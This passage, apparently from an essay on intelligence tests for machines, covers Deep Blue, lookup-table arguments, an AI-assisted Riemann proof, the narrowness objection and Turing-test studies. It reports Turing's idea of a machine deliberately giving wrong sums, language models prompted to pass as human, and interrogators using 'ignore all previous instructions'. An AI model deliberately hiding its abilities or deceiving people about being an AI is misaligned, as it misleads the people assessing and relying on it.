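But much of the computing had moved from the match to the training. AlphaGo Zero played about 29 million games against itself in 40 days. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. McCarthy's proposed limit of one second per move would not have covered any of this practice. A critic who thinks it matters how much computing a skill takes therefore now has to include the computing used to learn it.

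In 1997 McCarthy had little reason to expect learning to solve the problem. IBM's TD-Gammon had learned to play excellent backgammon by playing against itself, but Peterson noted that the method had generally not worked for games without chance, such as chess and Go.

### Steps that look blind

Many commentators in 1997 made a simpler objection than McCarthy's. They said Deep Blue showed no intelligence at all, because it searched through millions of moves "blindly" without understanding the position. McDermott answered them in an article he wrote just after the match. He agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to count as intelligent, but he thought blindness was the wrong reason.

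The commentators assumed that intelligent behaviour must come from intelligent steps. McDermott pointed out that such an explanation would never be complete, because the intelligent steps would themselves need explaining. Any real explanation has to break intelligent behaviour down into smaller pieces that are not intelligent. A brain presumably works because billions of neurons each carry out hundreds of tiny operations a second, none of which is intelligent. If anyone ever builds a truly intelligent computer, its computations will seem as blind as Deep Blue's.

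People often told McDermott that grandmasters don't examine 200 million move sequences a second. When he asked how they knew, they usually said that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so. McDermott replied that people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds. He doubted that grandmasters search as Deep Blue did, but he asked readers to suppose that most of their skill comes from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions they have studied. When the right one "just occurs to them", observers call it insight. If a computer did the same thing, everyone could watch it laboriously checking all 10,000, and nobody would be impressed.

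His other example was speech recognition. Many systems of the 1990s used hidden Markov models, a statistical method for working out which words probably produced a series of sounds. People have no idea how they recognise words, so it would be silly to argue that they can't do it this way because they have never heard of such models.

McDermott's reply defeats the argument from blindness, but it does not answer McCarthy's objection. McCarthy complained that the steps were the wrong ones, because they would fail on harder problems, not that they were mechanical. Checking a position against 10,000 remembered ones is just as mechanical as searching a tree, but a player who relied on memory this way might still manage on a board 32 squares wide.

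### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block, who supplied the Blockhead example, had already argued in 1981 against judging machines by behaviour alone, though doing so may seem natural if every mechanism looks blind up close. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* set out to refute the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

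Block asked readers to imagine every conversation that people could type in an hour. The number is finite, because a typist can produce only so many strings of letters in that time. A huge team picks out the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would answer, and records them on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence of that conversation. After the judge types another sentence, the machine keeps only the conversations that match all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.

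The machine would converse perfectly for an hour, yet Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the people who made the tapes had thought of every clever remark in advance. He compared the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own ability at chess.

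If Block is right, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it works internally, not just on how it behaves. He did not think that an intelligent machine had to work like a human brain. He thought that Martians who processed information differently could be intelligent, and so could a machine whose makers gave it general methods of learning and solving problems. On this view, the case against Deep Blue is weaker than the case against Block's machine, because apart from its stored openings, Deep Blue worked out moves that nobody had chosen for it.

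Programmers have built partial versions of such a table for simpler games. By 1997, Chinook, a checkers program by Jonathan Schaeffer and his team, had a database of all 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces. Once a game was down to eight pieces, Peterson writes, Chinook could look up the outcomes and play flawlessly.

A table for conversation would be vastly larger. Block considered a rough estimate that assumes 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour. That makes 10^1,500 possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

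McDermott's later paper gives a more careful count. He limits the judge to 500 characters at a time and mostly to the 10,000 most common words, and still finds about 10 to the power of 367 possible inputs at a single point in the conversation. The observable universe contains only about 10 to the power of 185 Planck volumes, units far smaller than any particle. Over 50 exchanges, the possibilities multiply to about 10 to the power of 18,350. McDermott's paper gives a somewhat smaller total, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a larger one from him, but all three are far more than could exist.

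Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence means. He added that physics might not rule the machine out, because if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, a small space could store an unlimited amount of information.

In an actual test, the physical limits matter more than Block allowed. Shieber (2006) proposes treating a pass as statistical rather than logical proof of intelligence, on weak assumptions about what could really exist, and says the change makes no conceivable practical difference. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so a conversation at 200 words a minute carries about 1,000 bits a minute. After about 37 seconds, there are more possible conversations than Planck volumes in the observable universe. A machine that talks sensibly for an hour on subjects of the judge's choosing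 must be working out its replies in some more compact way than storing every possible conversation.

Block thought that tricks might shrink the table, and suggested combining a smaller one with the keyword matching of Weizenbaum's ELIZA. McDermott answers that nobody has made a realistic proposal for shrinking it significantly without serious research on how conversation and knowledge work. He adds that anyone who claims it is possible has to produce the program.

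McDermott also doubts that the machine would be as stupid as a toaster. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. An automatic procedure could in principle work out in advance what the model would say in every possible conversation and store the results in a table. The table would then be a faster version of the model, and anyone who credits the model with thoughts would have to explain why the table has none. This weakens Block's argument, which depends on readers finding it obvious that the table can't think, though it doesn't prove that the table does.

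Defenders of behavioural tests can also redefine intelligence as the capacity to behave sensibly without explosive growth in a search, where each further step multiplies the work. This would exclude the lookup machine, and it follows Newell and Simon, whom Block quotes, in treating the prevention of such growth as the job of intelligence. Block replied that the new definition concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine. He added that it is unclear whether the machine must avoid the growth or only postpone it. If human thought only postpones it, as it may, a strict rule would exclude people. Chess programs would pass a lenient rule, because alpha-beta pruning allows a deeper search in the same time, although the work still grows exponentially with depth.

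### Proofs nobody had found before

In the 1957 speech in which they predicted a computer chess champion, Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. Proof is a good milestone in some ways, because other people can check it without trusting whoever found it, and a machine cannot look up the answer to an unsolved problem. But a correct proof does not show how the machine found it, and brute force sometimes succeeds in mathematics too. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, after about eight days of search.

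By early 2026, AI systems had solved several of the more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus were not persuaded that this showed general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they wrote that the proofs came mainly from the ability to "rapidly search, recombine, and iterate over existing techniques", a view they attributed to the mathematician Terence Tao. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, not because they were deep.

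Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, explained the difference between brute force and insight with a puzzle. Two opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard, and the task is to determine whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement. A person might notice that each domino covers one black square and one red, while the missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. Roitblat held that the generative AI models of the time could repeat such insights from the web but would not be able to solve an insight problem with no known answer.

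On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it for general readers in terms of how closely the prime numbers follow a simple rule. If each whole number x had a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime, there should be about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are actually 78,498. According to the hypothesis, the gap between the estimate and the actual count never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted, which is 1,000 for a million.

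Alpöge released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. By the next day the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed the proof with several checking programs. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the checks also showed the code states the hypothesis correctly and exploits no loophole in the software.

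This result refutes the point about obscure problems. Many mathematicians considered the Riemann hypothesis the most important open problem in their subject, and it had gone unsolved for 167 years.

Brute force in the strict sense can't explain it either. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about infinitely many numbers, the zeros of a function that Riemann studied. Computers had checked trillions of these zeros without finding an exception, but no amount of further checking could have proved the rest. Trying possible proofs at random would also be hopeless. With only two options at each of 1,000 steps, there are about 10 to the power of 301 candidates. A long Lean proof is manageable because it consists of lemmas, smaller results that the computer can check separately. Choosing the lemmas requires dividing the problem well, which is close to the partitioning that McCarthy found lacking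 in chess programs.

The claim that the proof only recombines existing techniques is harder to test, because the critics did not say what would count as a new technique. Human mathematicians also build most proofs from methods they already know. If the Riemann proof contains new ideas, the critics' description is wrong. Even if it only combines familiar methods in a new way, that was enough to solve the field's most famous problem, so recombination is not much of a reason to discount it.

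Their complaint that AI systems depend on people to set and correct their work has held up better. Alpöge is an expert, and the announcement does not show what Claude would have done without him. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse".

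Several mathematicians raised an objection similar to McCarthy's complaint about chess. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer. Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A proof can be correct and still teach people very little, just as Deep Blue could win without teaching researchers much about solving harder problems. This makes the proof less valuable to mathematicians for now, but it isn't evidence that the machine lacked insight. Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37, which was a good move before people understood it.

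Roitblat's checkerboard suggests looking at whether a method also works on other problems. The argument about colours settles boards of every size, whereas trying every arrangement has to be repeated for each one. Alpöge's proof already covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a whole family of related functions. Mathematicians will learn more once they have extracted the proof's ideas and tried them on other problems, which Aaronson expects to take years.

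## The narrowness objection: why one skill says less about a machine than about a person

McDermott thought the reason to deny Deep Blue intelligence was its narrowness rather than its blind search. It could win a game of chess, but it couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or discuss the game it had just won. If it had chosen its moves just as Kasparov did, looking at a couple of positions a second and judging them as he would, nobody could have called that brute force, but it would still have been able to do only one thing. McDermott took breadth to be the essence of intelligence, and he granted at most that Deep Blue was a "little bit" intelligent.

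When a person is good at chess, observers assume that he or she can also hold a conversation, find the way home and learn a new card game. Kasparov could do all of these things, and nobody thought to check. The narrowness objection is that a similar assumption about a machine is unjustified.

### Where the skill came from

Chollet (2019) makes the fullest case for the objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, using abilities that would also serve for learning many other things, so the skill is good evidence of those abilities. A machine can get the skill from its builders, who work out how to play the game and write down their conclusions as a program. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a proof. He concludes that there is "no task X" at which skill alone proves intelligence, except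 learning new skills across a broad range.

On this view, people who complain of the AI effect confuse a process with its product. McCorduck wrote of a chorus of critics who said "that's not thinking" whenever a program did something new. Chollet thinks the critics were right about the program, because the intelligence that went into making it was the programmers'. Hernández-Orallo had already made a similar point about Deep Blue, saying that the research team had really defeated Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer.

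Chollet also explains why able researchers had expected more from chess. In 1973 Newell listed the abilities that psychologists had found in human players, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. The list was right about people, but researchers wrongly assumed that a champion program would need the same abilities.

The argument depends on Chollet's view that intelligence lies in acquiring skills. Someone who follows Minsky, and asks only whether the task would require intelligence in a human, may call Deep Blue intelligent at chess regardless of who did the thinking. The disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" means. On either view, if the builders supplied the machine's skill at chess, we can't infer from that skill what else the machine can do.

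Builders can also give a machine a skill through enough practice. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good response, and responds to any new situation as it would to the most similar stored one. Because a computer can generate unlimited examples of a video game, the program could master any such game this way, but it would learn nothing about other games.

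He thought the learning systems of 2019 had much the same weakness. OpenAI Five, which played the team battle game *Dota 2*, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play, in a version restricted to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, described a DeepMind program that had reached "human level" at the Atari game *Breakout*, but whose play collapsed when his team changed the brightness of the screen, which doesn't bother people.

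### Programs that taught themselves

AlphaZero, which learned from the rules alone, is a harder case for the claim that the intelligence belongs to the builders. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that in chess it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised processors. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), it needed about 20 million games of practice. During training, it independently discovered the twelve openings that people play most often. Nobody at DeepMind had written that knowledge into the program, so the program was not simply a record of its builders' thinking about chess.

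The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that DeepMind had built more into its programs than it claimed. The programmers supplied tree search, the rules, the layout of the board and network layers that detect the same pattern anywhere on it. For AlphaGo Zero, they also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of a position. They left this out for chess, where it isn't true, and Marcus presumed that they based that choice on their own knowledge of the games.

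Self-play shifts some of the credit from the builders to the training process. Silver and colleagues note that Go suits their kind of network because its rules are the same all over the board. Chess suits it less well, since pawns move only forward and a queen can cross the board in one move. The method still learned chess with almost the same settings, so it has a little of the generality that Chollet asks for.

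DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026) a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. Marcus adds that these programs couldn't play on a board of a different size without retraining from scratch. They also couldn't answer simple questions about a game, such as whether black had more stones than white.

### How much a win at chess should count

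The likelihood ratio shows how the same win can mean different things for a person and a machine. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100,000 people with general intelligence reach champion standard at chess, since most never try, and that only 1 in a billion people without it would, if there were any such people. The likelihood ratio is then 10,000. Champions are rare in both groups, but the strength of the evidence depends only on how much rarer they are in one than in the other.

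In 1958 a well-informed observer might have given a machine built to play chess a 90 per cent chance of reaching champion standard if it had general intelligence and a 1 per cent chance if it didn't, because nobody knew another way to play that well. By the 1990s programmers knew that deep search on fast hardware would probably be enough, so a machine without general intelligence had, say, a 60 per cent chance.

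| Who wins at chess | Chance with general intelligence | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, before the specialised route is known | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Person, afterwards | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Machine, before | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| Machine, afterwards | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

An observer multiplies their prior odds by the ratio to get the new odds. A 1 per cent chance that the machine has general intelligence is the same as odds of 1 to 99. If the ratio is 90, a win raises those odds to 90 to 99, or a probability of about 48 per cent. If the ratio is 1.5, a win raises them only to 1.5 to 99, or about 1.5 per cent.

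The person who proposed chess as a test was sincere, and the engineers kept to the rules. The machine's win still lost most of its value as evidence of intelligence, because people had found another way to achieve it, by searching 200 million positions a second. No person can do that, so a human champion's win keeps its value as evidence.

In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would beat everyone. In effect, he gave a machine without general intelligence almost no chance of doing so. Deep Blue showed that this estimate was much too low.

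To lower the ratio, critics need some reason to think a specialised route exists, and the best reason is a system that has taken it. If they assume a trick after every pass, they can explain away any result. Chollet's slogan also needs a limit, because even if no single task can prove that a machine is intelligent, one task can be strong evidence as long as nobody knows a specialised way to do it.

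### Why one ability predicts another in people

In people, skill at one mental task predicts skill at others, though less than the popular respect for chess champions suggests. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players in overall cognitive ability. If scores follow a bell curve, the average player scores higher than about 69 per cent of non-players. Playing chess may not be the cause. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* points out that more able people may be more likely to take up the game and excel at it.

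The pattern extends well beyond chess. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With a correlation of 0.5, people one standard deviation above the mean on one test average half a standard deviation above it on another. A single general factor, which psychologists call *g*, accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores.

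*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains that psychologists disagree about why people's scores on different tests correlate. Some believe that one underlying capacity, such as processing speed, contributes to performance on every test. Others think that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores correlate because tests share some of them. A third possibility is that abilities help each other grow as a child develops. If either of the last two accounts is right, *g* summarises people's scores but doesn't cause them.

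All of these explanations depend on things people share, such as how their brains work and develop. Chollet compares *g* to physical fitness. If researchers tested people at sprinting, swimming and sit-ups, the results would correlate, because strong lungs help with all three. A motorcycle would win the sprint but couldn't swim at all. Its speed doesn't come from lungs, so it is no guide to how well the motorcycle would do in the other events. Deep Blue's skill at chess was just as poor a guide to its other abilities, because it didn't come from anything that would have helped with them.

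### Hard for people, easy for machines

People tend to choose milestone tests that they find difficult, but this is a poor guide to what will be difficult for a machine. Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but very hard, perhaps impossible, to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old.

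*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Moravec's explanation. Evolution has built a billion years of experience into the parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement, so people do these things well without noticing the work. Deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. A chess player therefore notices the effort of choosing a move, but not of seeing the board or picking up a piece.

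Part of the paradox is out of date. In 2021 Mitchell still counted carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and language models now do it well. Physical tasks are still hard for machines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which reports that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks.

Mitchell also warns about tests named after broader abilities than they measure. She takes the idea from McDermott, who in 1976 mocked programmers for labelling part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believing that it understood. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince themselves. Mitchell finds the same mistake in benchmarks such as the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which test only limited versions of the abilities in their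 names. By 2021 the best machines had outscored people on both, and one headline announced that "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Many such benchmarks also contain statistical patterns that let a machine answer correctly without the skill.

Names like these would do less harm if only people took the tests. Someone who does well on a reading test can probably also follow a contract or a novel, because these skills usually go together in people. Readers of the headline made the same inference about a machine without evidence that its skills went together too.

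### Systems that do many things

McDermott's complaint about Deep Blue doesn't fit today's general-purpose models, which write code, hold conversations and play games with one system. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which 39 such models competed at ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and word association. The models had different strengths. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same overall rating in an early round, but Opus 5 was stronger at checkers and Sol at poker and bargaining. Two people with equal overall ability might differ in the same way.

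General-purpose models can also discuss a game of chess, though the ones that researchers have rated are far from champion standard. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. (Both companies have since released stronger models.)

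The same researchers built QUEEN, a small chess-only system, by connecting a chess engine's network to a language model. It plays at a rating of 2697 and explains its moves in fluent English, but the explanations have weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol rated QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and its own 3.61.

QUEEN shows that builders can give a machine the talk as well as the chess, so it could pass part of McDermott's test and still be narrow. Any fixed list of extra skills has this problem. Chollet likewise objected to multi-task benchmarks because developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare a system for each one.

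Some evidence suggests that abilities are correlated in language models too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) compared 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in scores, a larger share than in people. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor among 591 models, though they left open whether it reflects intelligence or only what the models have learned. A high score on one benchmark is therefore a fair guide to a model's scores on others.

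The common factor in models' benchmark scores may be a poor guide to anything beyond those benchmarks. Krakauer points out that the models learn from much the same text and that labs improve them with the known benchmarks in mind, either of which could produce the correlation. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, but this explains only part of the correlation. When he removed the trend over time from a set of 19 models, the common factor's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent. He also found signs that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence.

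The models' breadth is most doubtful in vision. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported that people averaged 96.1 per cent on a set of visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops, while the best model scored 10.6 per cent. In November, *MarrBench* (2026) tested newer models on a different set of tasks, drawn from classic problems in computer vision, and the best scored about 65 out of 100.

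Models have closed the gap with people on simple everyday questions, at least for a single attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people but that some earlier model had got wrong. It includes only families of questions in which at least three of four people had solved the original version. Even with this selection in people's favour, individuals got 90.8 per cent of those original versions right, while the five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of the full set.

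The models were less consistent than these scores suggest. Kelly and colleagues gave them four versions of each question and four attempts at each version. The top five models got all 16 attempts right on an average of 86 per cent of the questions, a standard to which the study did not hold people. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers across all the models, so Moravec's paradox still describes their mistakes fairly well.

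Chollet's point about practice also still applies. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, and language models train on thousands of times as many. A model with that much experience may have learned many of its skills separately. If so, those skills would be weak evidence of how it would do at an unfamiliar task.

But training data can't have contained everything these models produce. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, nobody at Anthropic had a proof to put into the model. Programmers could explain Deep Blue's chess win by its specialised method. Nobody has shown that such a method produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so for now the proof is much better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's win was, even allowing for Alpöge's share in it.

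## Conversation and common sense as tests: the Turing test and Winograd schemas

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, chose conversation as a test partly because questions and answers can cover almost any field of human endeavour. A program that talks with a stranger may have to deal with chess, poetry and arithmetic within a few minutes, whereas a chess program needs to know only chess. A conversation test therefore seems to avoid the objection that it is too narrow, provided the interrogator asks about a wide range of subjects.

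### The imitation game and its forecast

Turing began with a parlour game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to say which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. If interrogators mistook the man for the woman in 40 games out of 100, a machine that fooled them in 40 out of 100 would have done as well as the man.

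Turing meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Typed answers prevented looks and voices from influencing the judgment. He also said he was asking whether some imaginable computer would do well, not whether the computers of 1950 would.

One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds the answer comes back as 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Later in the paper he explained that a machine would make such mistakes on purpose because perfect arithmetic would give it away, so from the beginning the game rewarded hiding some abilities.

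Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Llama 3.1 405B, which researchers later put through the test, needs more than 6,000 times as much storage as Turing specified if each of its 405 billion adjustable numbers takes up 16 bits.

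*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and the 70 per cent, which people often treat as the pass mark, belong to Turing's forecast, and that his criterion was the comparison with the man. In 1952 Turing said a machine would take at least 100 years to pass, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which takes him to have meant the unrestricted test. This is compatible with his forecast, since fooling three people in ten for five minutes is much easier than matching the man with no time limit.

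Scholars still disagree about whether Turing wanted anyone to run the test. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in the philosopher Jack Copeland's introduction to the 1950 paper, said Turing meant the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda", to make people take the abilities of computers seriously. Turing also declined to define thinking. In a 1952 BBC discussion, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes, he said he could offer little more than "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". But the 1950 paper does describe how to run an experiment, with several interrogators and statistics on how often they were right. Turing seems to have thought the experiment possible but not yet worth doing.

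### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each message for a keyword and applied a rule that turned the user's words around, so that "I am unhappy" might produce "How long have you been unhappy?" The role made the imitation much easier, because a therapist can answer a question with another question and seem to know nothing about the world without anyone finding it odd. Some users credited the program with understanding, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum had not built it to pass Turing's test and objected when people interpreted it that way. ELIZA showed that people can mistake a few rules for understanding when they have no reason to be suspicious, but not that they would do so while comparing it with a real person.

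From 1991 to 2019, the Loebner Prize contest ran Turing tests lasting 5 to 25 minutes. No program won its silver medal, which required fooling half the judges.

In June 2014, the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had fooled about a third of the judges in five-minute conversations, above the organisers' threshold of 30 per cent. Goostman claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges could attribute its ignorance to age and its odd English to nationality. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that the organisers mistook Turing's forecast for his criterion. They are right, though the result roughly fulfilled the forecast, fourteen years late. Because the persona excused the program from discussing most subjects well, its success was poor evidence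 of the breadth that made conversation attractive as a test.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The best-known claim that a machine has passed the Turing test comes from Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported two studies with five-minute games. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a third study with longer games.

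Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the human and a machine side by side, then said which was the human, how sure they were, and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation contained only eight messages.

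The researchers gave all the language models a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with useful background such as recent news. They also gave some models a persona, telling them to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

The main measure was the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. The win rate should be about 50 per cent if interrogators can't tell the two apart.

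| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
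| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

The study included ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. They correctly identified it as a machine about three times in four, so they were not simply guessing. Even so, ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o did without a persona.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, which is odd for a test of whether people can tell a machine from a person. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73 per cent of the time. The two witnesses did differ, but interrogators usually misread the difference. Jones and Bergen attribute this to interrogators comparing each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk. They also point out that if both witnesses were people, one might well seem more human than the other.

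Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though interrogators who tried this may have been better judges anyway. One of the reasons most often associated with a correct verdict was that the witness didn't know something any AI would know, so giving a wrong answer to a sum, as in Turing's example, would have been a good tactic for a machine.

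Critics can fairly ask how much of GPT-4.5's success was due to the prompt, since its win rate fell by half without the persona. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This is true, but the people who wrote the persona supplied knowledge of what looks human. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models "have the ability to appear human-like," but perhaps less ability to work out what that takes. The model still had to reply sensibly to whatever the interrogator typed.

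### Longer games and other judges

Five minutes is a short time to question two strangers at once. In the 15-minute study, 205 new participants from Prolific played 396 games, with nearly three times as many messages per conversation as in the five-minute games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Participants were again no better than chance at telling the two language models from humans, and they identified ELIZA slightly more often than before.

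Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They seated the players in separate rooms and set no time limit. They ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and 37 of Turing's original game, with a man and a woman. Interrogators were right in 16 of the man-and-woman games (43 per cent), so the men fooled them in 21. Turing's comparison required the machine to fool them about as often, but GPT-4-Turbo did so in only one game.

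They suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes, but their own data give this little support. The length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right, and the average game against the computer took 14 minutes, slightly less than the games GPT-5 won. The choice of model and instructions is a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was an old model when the latest version of the paper appeared in August 2026, and the researchers had told it to answer "in formal language". Their figures also offer a rough way to apply Turing's criterion to other models. The men fooled 57 per cent of interrogators, less than GPT-4.5's 73 per cent and GPT-5's 59 per cent, although the participants and conditions were different.

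For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) preregistered their prediction that a model would fail in Finnish, a language with far less text to learn from than English. To address the objection about prompts, they gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and had it write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it. The 36 games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed.

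The model passed if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, but with so few games, even a fairly large difference may not be significant. The published figures are compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong. The judges' mistakes are more informative than the pass. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and those who went by language were wrong more often than right. Judges who probed for the known weaknesses of language models did better.

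Nobody has yet reported a large three-party test with expert interrogators. Jones and Bergen found that participants who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than others, but they say specialists in AI or psychology are still worth testing. Expertise in the subject of the conversation may help. In 2025, Segersven and a colleague ran a test among rock climbers. The model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

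*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covered more than conversation. It included 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, including describing pictures and estimating colours.

### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a test that a program could not pass by playing a character. In 2011 he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, and the following year he set it out in detail with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. It consists of questions like this:

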